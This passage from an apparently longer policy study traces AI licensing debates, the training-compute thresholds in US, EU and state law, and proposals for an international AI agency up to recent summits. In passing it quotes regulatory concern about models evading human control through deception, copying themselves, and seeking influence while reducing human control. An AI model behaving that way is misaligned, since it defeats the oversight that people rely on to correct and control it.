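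OpenAI had been moving away from its 2023 position. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans, but not licenses, for the largest models. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had told senators in 2023 that, if he were in charge, he would first create a licensing agency. In May 2025 he testified before a different Senate committee and, according to the Washington Post, said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

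His reversal has several possible explanations. The 2023 offer may have been insincere, made when licensing was unlikely and goodwill was valuable. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risk, or about China. The politics had also changed, as a new president had revoked Executive Order 14110 and Congress was arguing mainly about whether to stop the states from regulating AI. Whatever the explanation, the company that did most to publicise licensing did not steadily support it.

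In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal safety evaluation programme before those models entered interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill is narrower than their 2023 framework and closer to what Amodei had asked for than to a general licence. Hawley's sponsorship is notable because his first position, in May 2023, was that agencies get captured and that people should just sue.

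In September 2026, senators of both parties reacted within days to the resignation at Anthropic that Lichtenberg describes. Talk of extinction clearly no longer puzzled them the way it had seemed to puzzle Blumenthal in May 2023. But their reactions are poor evidence of support for licensing, because a senator can express alarm about AI without being ready to vote for an agency that could stop an American company from releasing its product.

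## What papers and legal texts show about compute thresholds

Altman had told the Senate that computing power would be the easiest basis for a licensing threshold. Congress never created the licence, but by the end of the year AI developers had to report to the US government if they used more than a set amount of training compute, and EU negotiators had agreed on a different amount for the EU's own requirements. Legal definitions are easier to trace than speeches because lawyers copy them and anyone can compare the wording.

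### The arithmetic

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by having it predict each one and then correcting the parameters. For each token, the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another four. OpenAI researchers popularised the resulting rule of thumb in a 2020 paper on scaling:

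training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for this model. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 but well below the US threshold, which was 10^26.

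The US threshold is a total of 10^26 operations. A data centre that can perform 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach it, and longer in practice because chips never run at their theoretical maximum. Journalists often confused the total with a speed. CIO Dive and SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* both gave the US threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which no data centre came near.

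### Why compute appealed to regulators

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest case for using compute. It described a compute threshold as simple and objective, and noted that companies already plan their compute carefully for technical and financial reasons.

Because compute is expensive, a compute threshold also separates developers who can afford compliance from those who can't. The paper estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, so a university or small start-up was not going to cross that threshold unintentionally. The number of companies concerned was still small two years later, when Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten US firms building frontier systems.

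More compute reliably makes a model better at its training task, such as predicting the next word, but it is a weaker guide to danger because it doesn't reveal when the model will acquire a particular skill. Anderljung and colleagues cited abilities, including modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They replied to critics who had argued that these jumps only looked sudden because the tests used all-or-nothing scoring, saying that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. Whether or not the jumps were real, they wanted the threshold to identify models that could be dangerous, so that someone would test them.

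### From an idea to a number

Researchers were treating compute as a way to control AI well before ChatGPT. In 2018, Tim Hwang wrote about computing power and the social impact of AI. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese work on AI. In March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter, Yonadav Shavit posted a paper on how governments could monitor chips to check what companies had trained.

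Over the next two months, thresholds were proposed repeatedly, but always without a figure. The pause letter set its limit at GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute suggested defining that limit by training compute. OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) proposed international inspection above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a footnote that 10^26 FLOP was probably more compute than had been used to train any model by then. In the appendix, they used the same number as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous abilities, and as a possible threshold below which all models would be exempt. They didn't recommend it outright, and they said that none of the definitions they had considered seemed fully satisfactory.

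The paper's current text is a revision from November 2023, just after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the number could have come from the order. That is unlikely, because the paper puts "for example" and "say" before the figure and says its authors do not yet have confidence in any precise regulatory definition. If they had revised the paper to match the new order, they would surely have mentioned the order at that point.

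The paper has 24 authors. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and others came from universities and think tanks. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft, and one the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Shavit, also an author, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Another author, the lawyer Kevin Wolf, had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, which later administered the order's reporting rules. According to a note in the paper, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer. The paper therefore can't count as purely independent expertise or as a company position.

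### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed on 1 November, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Each company had to describe its training plans and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run a copy) and how it secured them.

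The third part of the report covered safety tests. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance, companies had to hand over any test results they had on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and "self-replication or propagation". Altman had suggested a test for self-copying to the Senate in May, and evaluators had already tried one on GPT-4 before its release, so the self-replication item probably did not come from any open letter.

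Until Commerce set its own criteria, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought the same amount of compute could be far more dangerous with some kinds of data than with others. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the centres' location and total computing power. Other provisions called for rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

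The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, even if they had reported an alarming test result. Its reporting requirements correspond to one of the three building blocks in *Frontier AI Regulation*, registration and reporting to give regulators "visibility". The order leaves out the licences that the paper discussed under enforcement.

The legal basis probably explains part of this restraint. Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The Act would have been a poor foundation for a licensing regime, which needed legislation from Congress. Some lawyers thought he had already stretched it too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises,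 and that regulating AI through it exceeded the president's authority.

### Where the number and the wording came from

An official explained at a briefing that the administration had chosen a threshold that would miss current models but probably catch the next generation, according to *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). This account is second-hand, from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, who was there. CIO Dive also quoted a senior official as saying the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market".

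Anyone with that aim who wanted a round number would arrive at 10^26. The research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that amount, so a threshold of 10^25 would have covered it. A threshold of 10^27 would have exempted roughly another twenty months of growth, assuming the doubling every six months that Epoch had measured. The shared number is therefore weak evidence that the drafters took it from Anderljung and colleagues.

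The definition of the models covered is much better evidence of a link between the paper and the order than the 10^26 threshold is. The paper gives four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading tailored disinformation, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading "human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order lists help for non-experts with weapons, then powerful cyberattacks, then "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It drops disinformation and adds nuclear and radiological weapons, but keeps the other items in the same sequence. Two groups of drafters could easily have chosen 10^26 separately, but they are unlikely to have both come up with the phrase about deception and obfuscation.

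Other parts of the definition are older. *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists among the definition's elements that the model "is trained on broad data" and generally uses self-supervision, meaning it learns from raw text without human labels. Those terms come from a 2021 Stanford report on foundation models, which *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes.

So the drafters seem to have worked from specialist texts, either directly or through people who knew those texts, as we would expect if proposals already in circulation shaped the remedy. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from October 2023, called the Anderljung paper the main existing proposal of its kind, which makes it an obvious source for an official to consult.

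It is harder to say whether the public warnings contributed. Their central fear, loss of human control, does appear in a presidential order. But the paper supports that item with technical work, much of it from 2022, before the open letters. It cites Dan Hendrycks, who later organised the extinction statement, so the warnings and the technical literature partly came from the same people. The closest match with the pause letter is the duties to report large models and large data centres, because its signatories had asked governments to track both. However, Shavit and others had already been working on that.

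The text is also consistent with company influence. The order placed no new reporting duty on any model then on sale, and an official told CIO Dive that the White House had not considered restrictions on systems already public. That suited the companies, but it also suited anyone who believed, as Anderljung and colleagues did, that existing models were not yet capable of severe harm. The wording isn't enough to separate these motives or to explain why the White House wanted an order in the first place, which is a question for insiders' accounts.

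Campaigners had proposed a much lower threshold. In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Miotti's *Taking control* called for a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a single international institution would be allowed to train anything larger. Below the cap, companies would need to show that their riskier models were safe before building them. No government adopted the cap. If alarm about extinction had determined the thresholds governments chose, one might expect them to be closer to 10^24.

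### The EU's "systemic risk" duties

The EU added a compute threshold to the AI Act only during the final negotiations, in the last months of 2023. The Commission's 2021 draft did not have one, and neither did the version that member states agreed in December 2022 or the Parliament's position of June 2023.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. As Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes, the Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can consider factors that compute doesn't measure, such as how many businesses use the model.

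These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly on documentation and copyright. Like the US, the EU doesn't require a licence, but its duties go further because developers must reduce risks as well as report them, and the Commission can impose fines.

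The Commission said that its threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whereas the American threshold was set too high to cover them. The European choice counts against the theory that companies wrote these rules to spare their existing products, at least in Brussels, where OpenAI had lobbied against treating its models as inherently high-risk.

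The recital that explains systemic risk lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes these risks to "international approaches", so by then EU drafters were borrowing from other governments' documents as well as from researchers. It also lists bias and discrimination, so extinction was not the drafters' only concern.

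### Objections to drawing the line in FLOP

*Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated the most damaging objection, that a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a clear example. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, yet V3 beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

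V3 also shows how training compute can be miscounted. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold. The correct count uses only the active parameters, but a regulator has to specify this. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* lists uncertainty about how to calculate FLOP among its objections, along with the broader point that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model.

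The standard way to keep a threshold from becoming obsolete is to keep revising it. Biden's order told Commerce to do so regularly, and the Commission has a similar power under the AI Act. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models become more efficient, much as some sums in US law rise with inflation. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order's threshold the first living example of its kind. LawAI later told California that updating may be the most important part of an AI policy. It added that a law can err in both directions, because regulators may gain enough experience with large models to stop worrying about them, while smaller models may become capable enough to need attention.

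People disagree about which way to revise the threshold, and the answer depends on a policy choice about what "frontier" means. If it means the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as companies spend more. If it means dangerous models, the threshold should stay the same or fall, and the law will eventually cover models far behind the leaders, as CSET pointed out.

Compute used after training is a separate problem. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, improved its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. Two users of the same model can get quite different abilities from it depending on how much compute they use per question, and a threshold on training compute does not account for this difference. Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, a technique called distillation, and the small one may be more capable than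 its own training compute would suggest. Lawmakers can count distillation and later fine-tuning towards the total. Extra compute used by customers is harder to include, because they use it after the developer needs to know which rules apply.

Some critics say any particular threshold is arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted by SecurityWeek, asked what would happen if 10^26 were "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". His objection would have some force against a ban, but the US order only required a company to tell the government about such a model. Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill used the same threshold, defended the number as a way to exclude models that testing had shown could not cause critical harm.

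Sara Hooker of Cohere made a more careful case in July 2024. She wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk, and that thresholds, as governments were using them, were likely to fail. Hooker also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has 24 authors. She may have changed her mind or never have agreed with that part, so a long list of authors is weak evidence of expert consensus.

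Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall he worried that companies might try to get similar performance while keeping their compute just under the threshold, especially if reporting endangered trade secrets. This seems more plausible for a company near the threshold than for the leaders, who have strong reasons to keep spending.

The best defence of thresholds accepts most of these criticisms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first, and a threshold could select which models to test. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to do some testing. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, accepted compute in 2025 as "an initial filter", while calling it an imperfect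 proxy for risk. This defence works for the most advanced general-purpose models. It is much weaker for small specialised models and copies made with little compute, which a legislature would miss if it relied on the filter alone.

### What happened to the thresholds

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing large models. In September 2024, it proposed a standing rule for regular reports, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the proposal kept the order's compute threshold for models but covered fewer data centres, because it raised the minimum connection speed between machines. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No publicly available model had passed 10^26 operations by September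 2024. Epoch later estimated that xAI's Grok 3 did so in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

Leicht anticipated this in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He argued that rules for models that don't exist yet are easy to attack because their burdens are immediate while their benefits are delayed and uncertain. He thought advocates would have done better to build expert institutions and wait for clearer evidence of danger. He conceded this advice is less persuasive if the danger arrives suddenly, without smaller incidents first.

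By then the threshold had reached state legislation. Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Anderljung and colleagues had calculated a similar cost for that amount of compute, though anyone could have made the same calculation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. Both opponents of regulation and people who wanted broader regulation could agree with that objection.

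Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with a quantity of compute "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order contains the same phrase, and the match is almost certainly not a coincidence, since hardly anyone would think to mention integers independently. The definition lasted less than fifteen months in federal policy but is now state law, more because legislators copied it than because they made a fresh judgement that danger starts at 10^26.

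| Text | Compute line | Duty above the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report plans, security and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed 2023) | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, plus $100 million in cost | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits | Newsom vetoed it |
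| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The later laws address some of the criticisms. California's SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning as well as the original training, and adds a test of company size so that a small firm avoids the full duties if it crosses the threshold just because compute has become cheap. New York's legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from larger ones, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Both states settled on publication and reporting requirements, which are much closer to the 2023 order than to the licences senators had discussed.

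The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties from August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

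Federal policy has turned away from compute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a brief flirtation with licensing the most powerful models. Trump then signed an order on 2 June 2026 that uses classified benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models". Altman had said in 2023 that he would prefer to measure abilities directly, as these benchmarks do. Arnold &amp; Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the order sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models before release. Biden's order compelled companies to report, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that Trump's does not.

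## What proposals and summit texts show about an international agency

An international agency had prominent supporters in 2023, including the UN Secretary-General, but it made the least progress of the three remedies. Licensing got as far as an outline in the Senate, and compute thresholds became law. Supporters of an agency usually named an existing organisation as a model without specifying the agency's powers, and the organisations they named do very different jobs.

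### Inspection, research and assessment

The IAEA uses visits, cameras and seals to check what countries declare. An AI equivalent would visit data centres or examine models, and might enforce a limit on what anyone could train.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share the cost of research machines that none of them would build alone. It has no authority over physicists elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to assess published research, and governments then approve the summaries. It does no inspections or experiments. A country can belong to the IPCC without changing anything at home, which makes the IPCC by far the easiest of the three to copy.

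All three ideas were older than ChatGPT. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) recalled proposing a CERN for AI in the New York Times in 2017, "to relatively little response". In 2018 the academics Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international organisation to coordinate AI regulation. At the end of that year Canada and France announced an expert panel modelled on the IPCC. It opened in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with a vaguer mandate.

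*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that a House of Lords committee had already suggested holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted the summit to address the ethical use of AI, and thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Boris Johnson raised killer machines at the UN in 2019 with a joke about "pink-eyed terminators". The idea of a summit and the institutional models therefore existed by 2022, and what changed in 2023 was the danger that governments wanted to discuss.

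### Who proposed what in 2023

Marcus tried again in April with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Their essay for The Economist, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, began with ChatGPT's record growth, then listed cybercrime, election misinformation, new toxins and, last, a risk to humanity about which "others speculate". Alarm about ChatGPT seems to have prompted the essay more than fear of extinction did. The name of their proposed International Agency for AI echoes the IAEA, but its job would be to find technical and governance solutions collaboratively, which is closer to research than to inspection.

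Two weeks later Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that the best hope was for leading scientists to collaborate on controlling the technology. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus took this as a sign that Hinton had independently reached a position very similar to Marcus's own. Marcus was looking for allies, and his reading is generous, since Hinton had described a research effort, not an agency.

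At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Marcus suggested "something like CERN", devoted to AI safety. Durbin asked how an international body would get authority over developers everywhere. Marcus said that was probably above his pay grade, but that companies might cooperate because training is expensive and no company wants to train 190 models to suit the rules of 190 countries.

Altman then asked to speak. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he conceded that calling for a global body "sounds naive", but cited the IAEA as proof that countries had managed it before. He argued that it could work because only a limited number of processors can train competitive models, and the US has power over the companies in that supply chain, so it could set standards that other countries would have to work with. This argument is stronger than the nuclear analogy because chips are scarce and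 a government can withhold them.

Marcus had not expected Altman's support. By his account, Altman told him before the hearing that he liked the idea of an international agency, and Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate. Altman may have got the idea from the Economist essay, from his own staff or from older writing on nuclear control.

Six days later OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) set out the most specific version any company offered. It proposed an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a threshold of capability or resources. Companies could start by following the rules voluntarily, and countries could then enforce them. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say.

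Altman and his two co-authors also suggested a joint project run by major governments, and an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. They thought the systems of the time carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies and did not need such measures. As with Altman's licence, the burden would have fallen mainly on models that OpenAI had not yet built.

The extinction statement came out on 30 May. On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed such warnings at a press conference that was mainly about disinformation. According to *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously." When a reporter asked about the letter signed by 350 scientists, he said he would favour an agency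 inspired by the IAEA. He liked the IAEA's combination of solid expertise and some limited regulatory functions, but stressed that only member states could create such an agency.

This link between an expert warning and an official's support for an agency is as direct as any in the public record, but the warning was apparently not the only influence. Guterres mentioned that his senior managers had recently met OpenAI's chief executive, and Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) described him as backing a proposal by AI executives. The scientists' statement seems to have given him a reason to take the subject seriously, while the idea of an agency came from a company.

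According to Marcus, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also called explicitly that month for a CERN for AI and for something like an IAEA. If Marcus reported him accurately, Sunak was endorsing both a laboratory and an inspectorate before his government had decided what its planned summit should produce.

By July, Guterres had widened his list of possible models for a new UN body. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for such a body and named the IAEA, the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). These organizations have so little in common that the list reads more like an invitation for governments to discuss options than a plan.

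Academics worked out more of the details. In July 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including Bengio, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which separated four jobs: building scientific consensus, setting standards and checking compliance, spreading access to the technology, and doing safety research. In August a group led by Robert Trager and including Reuel took up Durbin's question about authority. They modelled their proposal on aviation, where ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and other countries can refuse flights from countries that fail. An AI organisation would similarly certify countries instead of companies, and certified countries would refuse to trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

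Miotti's *Taking control* combined two of the models. His Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be a "CERN for AI" in a closed, secure facility, and the only institution exempt from his compute cap. It would also enforce the cap and maintain a "kill switch" for halting dangerous projects elsewhere. MAGIC would go well beyond the IAEA, which does not run the world's reactors. It is closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the US proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The Soviet Union refused, and eleven years later countries founded the IAEA, a weaker body they could accept.

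### Objections to an agency

Guterres gave the Security Council three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could cross borders "leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field. The second reason weakens the IAEA comparison most, because an inspector can find uranium by its weight and radiation but can't detect a stolen model that way, since it is only a file. Altman's point about chips resolves this problem only for future training runs, which an agency could anticipate by counting the processors in large data centres.

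The IAEA's record is also a reason for caution. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb. Countries accept inspections partly because the treaty that requires them also promises help with civilian nuclear power, and nobody in 2023 had worked out what an AI agency would offer in return. Access to advanced chips is one possibility, but the US was restricting China's access at the time.

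Others thought an effective agency would be dangerous. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* compared the Economist essay to Jonathan Swift's satirical *A Modest Proposal* and warned that an empowered government could punish people for unapproved uses. OpenAI wanted to keep an agency out of decisions about speech, which partly addresses this concern, and a country that wanted to censor AI could do so without international help.

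An AI body modeled on CERN or the IPCC would avoid most of these objections because it would have no power over anyone. But a joint laboratory like CERN would have to recruit scarce researchers from companies that pay them very well, and the IPCC takes several years to complete each full assessment, during which AI goes through several generations of models.

### From the draft to the Declaration

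Sunak had dropped the comparison with the IAEA by the week before the summit. On 26 October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement, the best-known expert warning, in full. He then said this was not a risk to lose sleep over and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Of the three institutional remedies, he chose the mildest, saying he would propose a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

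Negotiators had meanwhile been working on a joint statement. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported on a draft dated 16 October that warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of frontier models. In the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments changed "significant" harm to "serious" and softened "most dangerous" capabilities to "most significant". They kept the word "catastrophic" in a negotiation that included both the US and China.

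To describe how a catastrophe might happen, the draft said that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", a fear taken directly from AI safety research. The Declaration refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A reader who knows the field will recognise the same worry, but the new wording could also describe a machine that simply malfunctions. The negotiators' reasons for the change are not public. China or the US might have objected, or somebody may have thought the old sentence sounded like science fiction.

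The text does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", or the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the remaining text comes from older, more diplomatic sources.

| Wording in the Declaration | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|
| Capabilities "not fully understood" and "hard to predict" | The pause letter, on systems nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" |
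| "Alignment with human intent" | Technical writing on AI safety |
| "Frontier" AI | Policy papers, including Anderljung and colleagues |
| "Transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability" | OECD principles of 2019 |
| "Pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | UK policy, which used "pro-innovation" by 2021 |
| The digital divide and the Sustainable Development Goals | UN documents |

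The match with the pause letter is weaker than it looks, because researchers had been making that complaint about neural networks for years. The match with the OECD's AI principles is stronger. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted them in 2019 with Britain's help, and the G20 had drawn on them, so diplomats could reuse language their governments had already approved. In effect, the drafters added a few sentences from the safety researchers to a document that most of these governments could have signed in 2019.

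Those few sentences had more influence than the rest. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act five weeks after Bletchley, and the Act's recital on systemic risk contains an identical phrase about control, for which the Declaration is the obvious source.

The Declaration leans toward existing institutions rather than new ones, and uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times. Governments resolved to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. They left each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

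### What else the summit produced

All the governments present agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, with Bengio in charge of the writing. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every country would nominate experts and that the IPCC had inspired the idea. This was the biggest gain for the researchers who had issued warnings, because Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, now had an official role in telling governments what the evidence showed. He would also have to keep to that evidence, since his co-authors and the governments' nominees would include people who doubted the extreme risks.

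A smaller group, which did not include China, agreed on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies would let governments test their next models before release. Sunak said this went beyond companies marking their own homework. But no government could stop a release, and each government promised to build up its testing only "depending on their circumstances".

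Sunak said the testing agreement built on a separate G7 effort, the Hiroshima process. G7 leaders had started that work on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May, before the extinction statement, and on 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code asks companies to check whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves, or train other models. It is more specific about these dangers than the Declaration. Participants at Bletchley expected the G7 documents to serve as a baseline.

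The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants put off to later meetings. One would require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, which is close to licensing. Others would turn the companies' voluntary promises into law, or let governments test models early in training. An international agency is not among the eight. The host chose what to include, so somebody may have raised the idea in a session that the summary doesn't fully report. But British officials did record a proposal to presume models dangerous until tested, and a proposal for an agency would hardly have embarrassed them more.

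China was more open to a new institution, at least in its official statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Beijing's October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussions within the UN on establishing "an international institution to govern AI". China may have been more concerned with access to AI than with extinction, since the same document calls for sharing AI knowledge and leaving no country behind. It would also have more allies in a UN body than in a group of rich democracies.

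### The campaigners' own test

Before the summit, Miotti described what would count as an insufficient, an adequate and an excellent result. At an excellent summit, leaders would agree on concrete limits to scaling, commit to ending the race to AGI and recognise the urgent need for an international organisation. At an adequate one, all attendees would acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk, accept in principle that the most advanced systems must first be proven safe, and make an international regime a priority. An insufficient one would endorse voluntary measures, leave companies to govern themselves and allow scaling to continue.

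Bletchley did not meet any part of Miotti's standard for an adequate result. The governments acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm but not extinction, postponed the question of the burden of proof, and agreed to hold more summits but not to create a regime. They still did better than the result Miotti describes as insufficient, because they agreed on some common principles and planned for governments to do some of the testing.

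His test was also very hard to pass. Within two days, 28 countries, most of which had never discussed the subject together, would have had to accept the strongest form of the warnings. A diplomat would probably have counted getting both American and Chinese signatures on one document as a success. The test is still useful for a narrower purpose, because its adequate result is roughly what governments would have signed if the warnings had persuaded them of what the campaigners believed.

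### Institutes, summits and panels after 2023

The testing agreement led to the most durable cooperation. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes, and a formal network first met in San Francisco that November. Wasil and Durgin noted that China stayed outside. The network compares testing methods and has no power to inspect anyone. The American institute called this work a foundation for future international governance arrangements, about as close as the US government came to endorsing anything larger.

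Political support then weakened. France dropped the word "safety" when it named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the US and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement. Both countries also removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes that year. India hosted another summit in February 2026 that emphasized development and access. The summits have grown, but they focus less on the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

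Bengio's report lasted better, with an interim version published in time for the Seoul summit, a full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. It summarises research, as the IPCC does, and leaves policy to governments.

The UN built a second body of the same kind. In October 2023, Guterres launched the advisory body he had promised the Security Council (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). Its final report, in September 2024, considered an agency but did not recommend one for the time being, and recommended a scientific panel instead. It added that countries might need a body with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 members and a mandate to produce assessments that do not prescribe policy.

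The following month Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Altman's argument about chips depended on American power over their supply, so it could not help an agency overcome US opposition.

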